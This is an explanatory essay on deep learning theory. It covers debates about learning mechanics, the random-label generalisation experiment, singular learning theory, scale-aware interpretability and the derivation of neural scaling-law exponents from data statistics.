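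LawrenceC soon softened part of his verdict in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had judged work on infinitely wide networks mainly by the lazy limit, in which networks learn no features. After rereading the literature, he gave more credit to the rich limit, also known as mean-field theory, and to Tensor Programs, a framework by Greg Yang that covers both limits and extends to deep networks. Yang used it to derive a recipe for reusing a small network's settings in a wider one. LawrenceC had attributed this success to one gifted person, but he learned that Yang had built on the work of a Google Brain group that studied how signals pass through untrained networks. He concluded that deep learning theory had at least one tradition in which progress accumulated and predictions held up in practice.

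He had changed his mind only about the field's track record and kept his complaint about ambition. He still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why trained networks generalise, why particular architectures work, or which features a network learns. When a commenter doubted that Yang's recipe could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed that the recipe was not relevant to safety by itself.

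### Complexity in the data

Other critics think theorists have focused too much on the network and too little on its training data. Much of the support for this view comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, using the correct labels. They then trained the same network, with the same learning rate and other settings, on labels drawn at random, so a ship might be labeled a frog.

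Both networks learned to give every training picture its assigned label. On new pictures, the network trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time and the one trained on random labels 9.78%, about the same as guessing. Memorising the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels without retuning. Networks could also fit labels when researchers replaced the pictures with random noise.

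The experiment rules out a whole type of explanation for why networks do well on new data. Architecture, size, optimiser and settings were the same in both runs, so nothing that depends on these alone can explain why one network generalised and the other did not. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is a quantity of this kind. So is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit coin flips. To calculate it for n examples, give each example a random label σ of +1 or −1 and find the function h in the family that matches the labels best, meaning the one with the largest value of

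(σ₁h(x₁) + σ₂h(x₂) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n

The complexity is the average of this largest value over many sets of coin flips. If the family can fit any labels, some h matches every σ, so every product equals 1 and the complexity is 1, its highest possible value. The resulting bound then permits any error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples described by d numbers each. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than their network had.

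Uniform stability, another classical idea, measures how much replacing a single training example can change a learning algorithm's result. It also ignores the labels, so it is the same in both runs. Regularisation, which practitioners add to discourage memorisation, didn't explain the difference between the runs either. Randomly cropping the pictures and penalising large weights raised the accuracy with true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the network could still memorise random labels with the penalty in place.

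Average-case theories handle random labels better than worst-case bounds do, because they can take the labels as an input. In kernel regression, the predicted error depends on how well the labels line up with the directions that have the largest eigenvalues. Random labels don't favor any direction, so the theory predicts performance no better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the corrupted share grew. A good theory of aggregates should be able to predict that curve, but only if it includes a description of the data.

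A common response to the experiment is that gradient descent tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole family of models to a small difference between training and test error, but no theorem makes the same link for the simplicity of one model within a family. On their reading, the appeal to simplicity therefore relies on an assumption that nobody has argued for. A bias toward simple functions helps only if the true labels follow a function that is simple in the same sense, which depends on the data.

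A commenter on LawrenceC's review concluded that the field needs a more data-centred theory. The commenter thinks the theory of learning has become impressive but is still hard to connect to the largest language models. This difficulty suggests to the commenter that the missing complexity is in the data, because the theory is good. If it were poor, nobody could tell where the difficulty lay.

The commenter then drew on statistical physics, where gas-like behavior is very general and hardly depends on how the molecules interact, but the strength at which a material fractures can depend sensitively on the particular sample. Two steel bars with the same density and stiffness, for example, may break under different loads because one contains a small crack. Physicists have learned to ask which properties are generic, and the commenter wanted deep learning theorists to do the same, but expected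 the properties of neural networks to range between the two extremes. In the commenter's view, most of the theory's successes concern whether signals get through a network without dying out or exploding, which reveals little about structured computation.

The commenter gave a comparison of tasks as an example of what is missing. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but a theorist who had only the loss functions for the three tasks, and didn't know what they meant, would have no principled way to work that out.

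LawrenceC disagreed. He argued that theorists in 2016 also had sophisticated tools that failed, so further failures are weak evidence of where the difficulty lies, and that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must refer to the data or to the function being learned. He also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning, or why an adequate explanation should exist at all. The commenter had appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems, but LawrenceC pointed out that under these theorems generalisation requires a suitable learner as much as structured data, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data.

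That last point supports the position of Simon and colleagues, who want a theory of data and a theory of learning together. Wanting both doesn't produce the theory of data, though. A sympathetic researcher wrote in *thoughts on learning mechanics* that no satisfying one had turned up yet. The closest candidate there was the single-index model, in which the correct output is

y = g(w · x)

The input x may consist of thousands of numbers, but the output depends only on its position along one direction, w, through some curve g. The model captures the idea that most variation in the data is irrelevant to the task. Theorists have worked out how the shape of g affects how hard w is to find, but the model is still far too simple to describe text.

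Measurements suggest that the loss is more like gas pressure in some respects than in others. In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, the exponent hardly depended on the architecture but differed considerably between kinds of data. A theory of aggregates can account for this if the exponent depends on a few measurable statistics of the data, which the theory can take as inputs. But if the exponent depends on countless details of the text, the commenter is right and a better theory of learning won't help much.

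### Features, circuits and the geometry of the loss

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think the right things to describe are inside the trained network. They assume that a network stores intermediate results as features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms a person could understand. If they are right, some of the apparent complexity of training comes from following individual parameters, which are the wrong units. LawrenceC gave an example in favour of this approach in his exchange with the commenter. Small models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, led to tools called sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading developer uses variants of them in production. LawrenceC thought this simple work had arguably been more productive than all of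 deep learning theory.

Singular learning theory starts from the shape of the loss surface. Sumio Watanabe set out its mathematics in a 2009 book, and some interpretability researchers now use it to study how structure develops during training. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a sequence of posts on LessWrong, argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and predicts that a useful theory will build on singular learning theory.

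Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function. Near a good setting, the weights can often move in some directions with almost no effect on the loss, and theorists call such a region degenerate. In a network with a single weight w, for example, the loss might rise from its minimum as w² or as w⁴. The loss stays within 0.0001 of the minimum for w between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first case, and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second, a range ten times as wide.

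In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The power λ is called the learning coefficient, and it is 1/2 for the w² valley and 1/4 for the w⁴ valley. In a valley that curves upwards in all of k directions, λ is k/2, half the number of parameters. Degeneracy makes λ smaller, so a network with a billion parameters can have a much lower λ than its size suggests. This is one reason to think that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity.

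To see how this could shape learning, imagine a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that explain the data better. After n examples, the cost of a region is approximately

n × (average loss in the region) + λ × log n

and the learner puts most of its belief where the cost is lowest. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 nats higher than region B, but its learning coefficient is lower by 10. A is preferable as long as 0.001n is less than 10 log n, which is true up to about 117,000 examples. Near that point, the odds swing from ten to one in favour of A to ten to one in favour of B within about 5,000 examples. Researchers who use the theory hope to understand training as a series of such transitions, each from a simpler and less accurate solution to a more complex and more accurate one.

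Readers of LawrenceC's follow-up post argued about how much the Bayesian picture explains about real networks, which learn by gradient descent. One defender of the theory said it shows that very large models need not generalise poorly, which would have saved theorists years of confusion, but conceded that it does not explain why gradient descent generalises. Another commenter objected that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

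A critic raised a more technical objection about the term λ log n. The formula drops smaller terms, which is safe only if n is large enough, and the critic guessed that networks often settle on the right solution well before n gets that large. The defender replied that approximations of this kind work throughout physics and that only experiments can show where they hold. The critic thought theorists could also settle some cases by calculation. The defender also expected the Bayesian weights of different regions to govern where gradient descent tends to go, but admitted that this work had yet to be done.

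Simon and colleagues describe singular learning theory researchers as seeking the same fundamental theory as they are, but with a different toolkit. The description fits because that theory's learning coefficient is also an aggregate quantity. Like sharpness, it summarizes a region of a space with billions of dimensions in one number. The two approaches disagree about which aggregates explain the most.

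Mechanistic interpretability is further from learning mechanics because it studies features and circuits, which have meanings. Simon and colleagues note that its researchers do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and they list a definition of "feature" among their own open problems. Without these definitions, nobody can say what a complete account of a network would contain or how close anyone is to one. The field is also split between an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants to make targeted changes to models. Internal structure may still be the right target, but the critics' preferred theory is at least as unfinished as the one they criticise.

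### Choosing a resolution

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a target between single numbers such as the loss and the full detail of the weights. They want interpretability tools with adjustable resolution, based on the renormalization group, a procedure from physics that repeatedly averages over small blocks. Sparse autoencoders already behave a little like this. When researchers give one more features, a coarse feature for "scientist" may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But the researcher picks the number of features, and nothing guarantees that it matches the finest structure the network has learned.

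In this scheme, the analyst starts with a large set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, an observable to preserve, and an error budget. The observable might be performance on a task or a measure of some dangerous behaviour. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect the observable, and a bound on the effect of everything left out. A feature's relevance therefore depends on the chosen observable, so a feature that matters for grammar might not matter for deception.

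They call the property they need separation of scales. If a network has it, altering only the discarded features cannot change the observable by more than a stated amount. This is stricter than requiring the discarded features to be usually small. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of features, the allowed error is 0.1, and one feature usually has a size of about 0.01. With a weight of 1, the feature usually contributes about 0.01 and looks safe to ignore. With a weight of 100, it contributes about 1, which exceeds the allowed error. Even with a weight of 1, it exceeds the allowed error if some rare input makes it jump to 5. The auditor in LawrenceC's objection is worried about this kind of input, which an average-case theory would treat as negligible.

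Simon and colleagues also want a theory at the right level of resolution, and they cite this proposal as one of several calls for rigorous foundations that learning mechanics should help to supply. The main difference is that learning mechanics aims for accurate averages, while scale-aware interpretability aims for limits on what those averages conceal.

The proposal is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues expect a rigorous separation of scales to hold in toy models and under restricted conditions, and hope to generalize from those cases. They would ideally have a strict bound, but consider a probabilistic one more reachable. In physics, distance or energy gives a natural ordering from fine to coarse. Networks have several candidates, such as the strength of a direction in the spectrum or the length of a passage of text, and nobody knows which to use. The best example so far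 is diffusion models, in which the noise level separates the layout of an image from its texture. Even a good coarse description of a network might need very many features.

They also warn that a coarse-graining can be formally valid and still lose the information that people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse version of Rule 110, for example, was perfectly predictable but left out everything interesting. And some networks may have no separation of scales for the behaviours that matter most. A small crack determines when a steel bar breaks, and if a few obscure features similarly determine when a model misbehaves, no coarse description will be safe for predicting misbehaviour.

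### Which explanations are worth having

If a network can be described at several levels, researchers need a criterion besides accuracy for choosing between them. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that a perfectly accurate explanation of any network already exists, because anyone with the weights and an input can compute every activation, the output, the loss, and the next change to every weight. This explanation predicts everything the network does but provides no general principle, so it rarely helps with an open problem.

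Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations by whether they are useful beyond the original case. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which account for one observation after the fact, from broad explanatory theories, which researchers can test and revise in new settings. They constructed a parody of the narrow kind using two known effects. In double descent, a network's test error falls, rises, then falls again as the network gets larger. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. They rounded the weights of networks that showed these effects and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance in both cases, without using the test labels.

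The parody is a problem for both sides. Its complete account in terms of weights shows that more detail doesn't make an explanation better, which supports Simon and colleagues. But the number of prime weights is an aggregate quantity, and it follows the curve. A theory of aggregates that merely reproduces known loss curves could therefore explain just as little, and LawrenceC complained that learning mechanics has mostly been used to account for known facts. The prime-number theory is flawed because it gives us no reason to expect it to work on another network.

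Jeffares and van der Schaar also doubt that many of the puzzles theorists work on matter in practice. Double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including those by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups, and attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed. The two still think such effects are useful as test cases. Double descent made theorists reconsider the old rule that models only get worse as they grow past their best size, and work on grokking led other researchers to find and fix a numerical instability in a standard component of networks. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which theory will prove useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that researchers and funders make such estimates all the time.

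Their standard is pragmatic, and a theorist who mainly wants to understand learning may reject it. Part of the wider dispute is also about what people want from a theory, which no experiment can settle.

The sides also disagree on four questions of fact. The first is whether theorists can derive loss curves and scaling exponents from the structure of the data. *thoughts on learning mechanics* notes that an exponent is a single number that has to combine everything about the data, the architecture and the training algorithm, so predicting it correctly would suggest that theorists had found the right concepts. The second is whether the predictions still hold when the conditions change, as they should if the loss is a generic property like the pressure of a gas. The third, which matters to people who care about abilities or safety, is how much they can infer from the loss about what a model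 can do. The fourth, which matters to engineers, is whether any of these theories has helped someone train a better network or train one more cheaply.

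## Deriving a loss curve from the structure of the data

Theorists can derive an entire loss curve, with little algebra, for a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. The curve is a power law whenever two properties of the data are power laws. Real networks change their features as they learn, so it is less clear how much of the derivation applies to them.

### Gradient descent on a linear model

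Take a model with the output

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The features φ are fixed functions of the input x, and training changes only the weights w. We assume the features average zero and are uncorrelated, and write λ_k for the variance of the kth feature. Rotating the coordinates puts any linear model into this form. For photographs, the first feature might be overall brightness, which varies a lot from picture to picture, and a much later one might be a fine texture that hardly varies.

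Suppose the correct answers come from the same formula with unknown weights w*. The features are uncorrelated, so the cross terms average to zero, and half the mean squared error is

L = ½λ₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + ½λ₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …

The slope of the loss with respect to w_k is λ_k(w_k − w_k*), which doesn't depend on any other weight. If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth process called gradient flow, and each weight closes its own gap independently:

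d(w_k − w_k*)/dt = −λ_k(w_k − w_k*)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The gap shrinks as exp(−λ_k·t). The loss contains the square of the gap, so it shrinks twice as fast in the exponent:

L(t) = s₁·exp(−2λ₁t) + s₂·exp(−2λ₂t) + …

The number s_k is the part of the starting loss that comes from feature k. Theorists call these features, which are independent directions, modes, and they call the list of λ's the spectrum. Anyone who knows the spectrum and every s_k can draw the loss curve before training starts.

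### From a spectrum to a power law

Each mode decays exponentially, but the sum can behave quite differently. Suppose λ_k = k^(−a) and the loss shares are proportional to k^(−b), with b greater than 1 so that the starting loss is finite. (These a and b describe the data and are not the exponents in the standard scaling law.)

At time t, a mode has mostly disappeared from the loss if 2λ_k·t is much larger than 1, and training has barely touched it if 2λ_k·t is much smaller than 1. The border between the two lies at the mode K where

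2K^(−a)·t = 1, so K = (2t)^(1/a)

The remaining loss is roughly the sum of the shares beyond K. For large K, the sum of k^(−b) over all k > K is about K^(−(b−1))/(b−1), so

loss ∝ K^(−(b−1)) ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a)

Treating the border as sharp is an approximation. Keeping the exponentials and replacing the sum with an integral gives the same exponent but a different constant in front.

With a = 1.5 and b = 1.3, the exponent is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. At t = 500, the border is at mode 100 and about 20% of the starting loss remains. At t = 5,000, the border is at mode 464 and about 12% remains. Training for ten times as many steps reduces the loss to 10^(−0.2), or about 63%, of its earlier value, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many steps. Progress slows because later modes take longer to learn. Mode 464 takes ten times as long as mode 100.

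*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) contains a rigorous version for a model with M modes, in which the power law holds until t is about M^a, or about a million with 10,000 modes and a = 1.5. After that, only the slowest mode is left, and the loss falls exponentially. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) drops the assumption that the modes with the largest eigenvalues also have the largest loss shares. The loss curve then depends on how much of the target lies in modes that learn very slowly. If the share of the target in modes with eigenvalues below λ shrinks as λ^q, the loss falls as t^(−q). In the example, q is again 0.2.

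The same two lists also give an exponent for model size. A model with only the first p modes cannot remove the loss from later modes, which is proportional to p^(−(b−1)), or p^(−0.3) in the example. The size exponent is therefore 0.3, compared with 0.2 for time. If each step uses compute in proportion to p, the balancing argument used for the standard scaling law gives an optimal size that grows as C^0.4 and a number of steps that grows as C^0.6. The reducible loss then falls as C^(−0.12), so ten times the compute reduces it to about 76% of its previous value.

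Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, also found different exponents for time and size in a fuller model with random features. In that model, it is best to increase the number of steps faster than the number of parameters. Maloney (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that the model's performance levels off when the data's power law ends.

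### Adding a finite data set

So far the model has had unlimited data. To find out what it can learn from n examples, theorists usually study kernel regression, which uses a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs, called the kernel, K(x, x′). Every kernel has its own modes and eigenvalues, which play the same role as the features and variances above.

In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) derived the average test error from a quantity they call learnability. A mode's learnability is how much of it appears in the prediction when it is the target and the model trains on n examples, averaged over training sets. It is 0 if the model learns nothing of the mode and 1 if the model learns it completely. They proved that without a ridge (a penalty on large weights), the learnabilities of all the modes add up to n. Each new example therefore adds one unit of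 learnability, which is divided among the modes.

The learnability of mode i is

ℓ_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

and the condition that the learnabilities add up to n,

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n

determines κ. The model has learned modes whose eigenvalues are far above κ and knows almost nothing about those far below it. As n grows, κ falls. The test error is

[n/(n − Σ ℓ_i²)] × [Σ (1 − ℓ_i)²·v_i² + ε²]

where v_i² is the target's share in mode i and ε² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The second bracket contains what the model has yet to learn, plus the noise. The first bracket is always greater than 1, and it measures how much the model makes things worse by mistaking noise and unlearned modes for modes it can learn.

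For the earlier spectrum with a = 1.5 and 1,000 examples, the condition gives κ ≈ 0.00012. The learnability is about 0.89 for mode 100, 0.5 for mode 414 and 0.03 for mode 4,000, and the first bracket equals 1.5. With b = 1.3 and no noise, the error falls as n^(−0.3), so ten times as much data halves it.

Noise can change this exponent. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) treats a simplified noisy problem in which the error at time t has two parts:

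Σ exp(−2λ_i·t)·v_i² + (1/n)·Σ (1 − exp(−λ_i·t))²

The first part is the falling curve derived above. The second part grows during training as the model fits more of the noise. For the example spectrum, stopping at the best moment leaves an error that falls as n^(−0.3/1.3), or about n^(−0.23). Ten times the data now leaves 59% of the error instead of half, with the same spectrum and target.

### How closely the measurements matched

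Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, derived an equivalent error formula using a method from statistical physics. They tested it on two handwritten-digit tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same in both tasks, but the 0–1 target had more of its weight in the top modes. The formula therefore predicted that the model would need fewer examples to learn the 0–1 task, and it did. The measured errors, averaged over 50 repetitions, were close to the predicted curves for both tasks. The theory strictly applies only to very large data sets, but the formula described the average error well even with a few examples.

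Canatar and his co-authors also predicted that noisy answers would make the error rise with more data before it fell, and found this in experiments on the digits and on CIFAR-10.

Simon, Dickens and their co-authors tested networks as well as kernels. The networks had four hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and the targets were patterns on artificial data and pairs of classes from two image collections. Predicted and measured errors agreed well in every case. In one experiment, they still agreed well when the layers were only 20 neurons wide.

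The formula also accounts for a pattern in loss curves that other researchers had seen in networks trained on images. Networks with different amounts of training data had nearly the same test error early on, and then the curves separated one by one, starting with the smallest data set. Training time determines κ early on, so extra data makes no difference until later, when n determines κ and extra training no longer helps.

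These are strong results, but to use the formula, a researcher must know the kernel's modes and the target's share in each one. Canatar and his co-authors obtained these from the data set and its correct answers. Theorists therefore call the formula the "omniscient risk estimator". It shows that the spectrum and the target determine the loss, but a developer with only n examples can't use it directly to forecast the benefit of collecting more. Other researchers have derived estimators that need only the training data.

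The derivation is also only partly rigorous. Simon, Dickens and their co-authors proved that the learnabilities add up to n, but to get the error formula they assumed that independent Gaussian variables could replace the kernel's features without changing the result. Experiments support this assumption.

### The neural tangent kernel

The kernel for a very wide network comes from its gradients. In the lazy limit described earlier, the network is approximately linear in its weights. The features of this linear model are the rates at which the output changes with each weight, so the similarity between two inputs is

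K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), is computed by multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight. If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. Since the weights hardly move, the kernel stays as it was at the start of training, and all the results for linear models apply.

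Theorists can sometimes derive the spectrum itself. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives a power law for the eigenvalues, mainly from the places where this kernel is not smooth, and then uses it to derive a power law for the loss over training time.

### What fixed features leave out

This solution is limited to models whose features never change. Suppose the answer is a purely cubic function of the input's position along one hidden direction, an example of the single-index model. The input consists of 100 numbers and lies on a sphere. There are 171,600 independent cubic patterns on this sphere, and a kernel that treats all directions alike gives them all the same eigenvalue, and therefore the same learnability. Since the learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of training examples, each pattern's learnability is at most n/171,600.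 To reach a learnability of 0.9, the kernel needs more than 154,000 examples.

A network that learns features can do better by turning its hidden weights towards the relevant direction. It then only has to fit a function of one variable. The number of examples it needs to find the direction depends on that function. A theory with a fixed kernel can't describe this search, so it overestimates how much data such a network needs.

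The gap can be exponential for other targets. Simon, Dickens and their co-authors considered parity, which is whether a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, contains an odd or even number of +1s. For odd d, any kernel that treats all directions alike needs at least 2^(d−1)·(1 − √E) examples to bring the mean squared error down to E. With 31 inputs and a target error of 0.25, that is over 500 million examples. However, parity is hard for many learning algorithms, so it is weaker evidence than the cubic example of what feature learning adds.

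Language models learn features such as grammatical roles and word meanings during training. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues conclude in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance on how these models improve with data. Simon and colleagues compare kernel regression and similar models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to build intuition for harder systems. Using kernel regression this way is reasonable, but a spectrum computed before training doesn't give a language model's scaling exponent.

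### Other explanations of the exponents

One explanation relies on the dimension of the data. A photograph of a face contains millions of numbers, but photographs of a face vary mostly in a few ways, such as angle and lighting, so they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. Suppose a network with p parameters divides a D-dimensional manifold into about p pieces and fits a linear approximation on each. The pieces have sides of length p^(−1/D), and the error on each is proportional to the square of its side, so the squared error is proportional to p^(−4/D). Papers including *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derive scaling laws from such a manifold. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. A defender could instead measure the dimension of the network's internal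 representations, but these depend on training as well as on the data.

A second explanation is superposition, in which overlapping features interfere with each other. The squared overlap of two random directions in n dimensions averages 1/n, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference, however common or rare the features are. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Liu and others showed in 2025 that superposition can produce a power law even when the input features contain none.

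In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) also derived a loss that falls as one over the number of neurons, but with a different argument. They found in toy problems that the loss on each subtask was inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, and that growing the network increased every subtask's allocation by the same factor. From this they reproduced the Chinchilla scaling law.

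Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose predicting the text requires skill k with a frequency proportional to k^(−b), and each use adds the same amount to the loss until the network has learned that skill. Once the network has learned the first m skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the sum of k^(−b) over all later skills, and therefore to m^(−(b−1)).

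This is the same sum as in the linear model, except that each term drops suddenly instead of decaying. A test of a single skill would show a jump, but the total looks smooth because almost all the drops are small. With b = 1.3, learning the first skill removes 25% of the initial reducible loss, the hundredth removes 0.06% and the thousandth 0.003%. After m skills, the next one removes about 0.3/m of the reducible loss that is left. After a thousand skills that is 0.03%, which is far too little to see on a graph.

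If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, m is proportional to model size and the size exponent is b − 1, or 0.3. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, m grows as d^(1/b), where d is the number of training tokens, and the data exponent is (b − 1)/b, or 0.23.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the size exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which a network trained with certain optimisers learns the skills one after another at equal intervals, so the two exponents are equal.

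Michaud and his co-authors also looked for skills in real language models. They used the models' gradients to group predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the exponent that the scaling of language models would require. The comparison depends on how that scaling is measured. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models and included an irreducible loss, which Michaud's team had left out, the exponent for model size nearly doubled.

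### Predicting exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues use two measurements of the text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data. The first is how much context helps to predict the next token. For example, a reader can often guess the next word from the whole sentence, but rarely from "the" alone. They assume that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). The second is how strongly tokens depend on each other at a distance. For each distance n, they count how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs than it would by chance, take the strongest pattern in the resulting table, and assume that its strength falls as n^(−β).

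The derivation has three steps:

1. In a sample of P tokens, random fluctuations in the counts have a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect a dependence at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this.
2. The longest useful context is therefore about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that range, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains at that range, which is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

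The predicted data exponent is γ/(2β). The team tested this prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each dataset and fitted exponents to the lowest losses they obtained.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (value of context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
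| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 data sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all data sizes fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 sizes) |

The theory predicts that training on ten times as much TinyStories data will extend the useful context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the reducible loss to 65% of its earlier value. It also correctly predicts a steeper curve for TinyStories than for WikiText. The exponent fitted to TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger data sets, until it only just overlaps the prediction. The team expected such a departure once the useful context approaches the model's maximum context length.

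A more detailed test supports the mechanism as well as the exponent. The team measured the loss separately for predictions made from n = 1, 2, 3, ... tokens of context. These curves look quite different, but the theory implies that they should coincide after rescaling the loss by n^γ and the amount of data by n^(2β). They did for both texts, except that the curves for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories matched best with β near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would give a loss exponent of 0.25, but the model's actual loss curve was compatible with 0.185. The team did not explain this discrepancy.

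γ comes from the losses of trained models, so the paper's description of the prediction as having no free parameters is true only of the last step. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so the team trained language models and fitted γ to how their loss fell with context length. This curve is different from the one they predicted, and several architectures gave consistent values, but the result is not strictly an a priori prediction because it depends on measured losses. For WikiText, the central value of γ rests on three points. The correlations in that dataset follow different power laws at short and long distances, and the team used the one for distances up to 32 tokens, where the useful context fell in their experiments.

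The theory predicts only the exponent for data, not the height of the curve or the exponent for model size. It also assumes fast learning within the useful context, an assumption the team checked for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Useful contexts in their experiments reached a few tens of tokens, while leading models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions.

### Power laws from data without power laws

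Barkeshli and his co-authors tested whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. They generated random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links, with each step equally likely to go to any linked point. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point in a walk.

The loss still followed a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the curves better than exponentials did, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

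Sampling error alone would produce a power law in the amount of data, which makes the one found here less surprising. If someone learns the walk by counting how often each step occurs, the error in each estimated probability shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. The extra cross-entropy depends on the square of that error, so it falls as one over the amount of data, which is an exponent of 1. This argument doesn't explain why the transformers' data exponent was 0.75, or why loss follows a power law in model size.

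The result refutes the general claim that scaling laws must come from power laws in the data. Barkeshli's group suggest that power laws might instead develop in the network's internal activations. The result doesn't refute Cagnetta's theory, because the theory leaves the exponent open when all the learning takes place within a context of one token. This is the case for a random walk, where the next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't improve prediction and γ has no meaning.

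They also made the data gradually more like language. They began with text in which each token depends only on the one before it, then used text generated by a one-layer transformer, text generated by a two-layer transformer, and finally real web text. In that order, the average size exponent was 0.98, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50, and the average data exponent was 0.55, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.41. The group measured these exponents but offer no formula that predicts them.

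### How much a matching power law proves

An observation is evidence for one theory over another only if it is less likely under the other. Theories that start from a spectrum, a manifold, overlapping features or a list of skills all predict a power law, so finding one does little to help researchers choose between them.

Matching the exponent is also weak evidence for a theory if the theorist can adjust an input afterwards. Hoffmann's group fitted a size exponent of 0.34, and four explanations can closely match it, though they can't all be the main cause. A 12-dimensional manifold gives 4/12, or 0.33. A loss that falls as one over the width gives the same number if depth grows in proportion to width, because the number of parameters then grows as the cube of the width. The skill model and the linear model both give 0.34 if b is 1.34.

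The theories are easier to tell apart when one input has to account for two exponents. With b = 1.34, the skill model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, compared with Hoffmann's 0.28. The linear model has a second parameter, a, which a theorist can choose to fit the second exponent. The skill model is therefore easier to refute, and its near miss is more informative than a perfect fit by the linear model would be.

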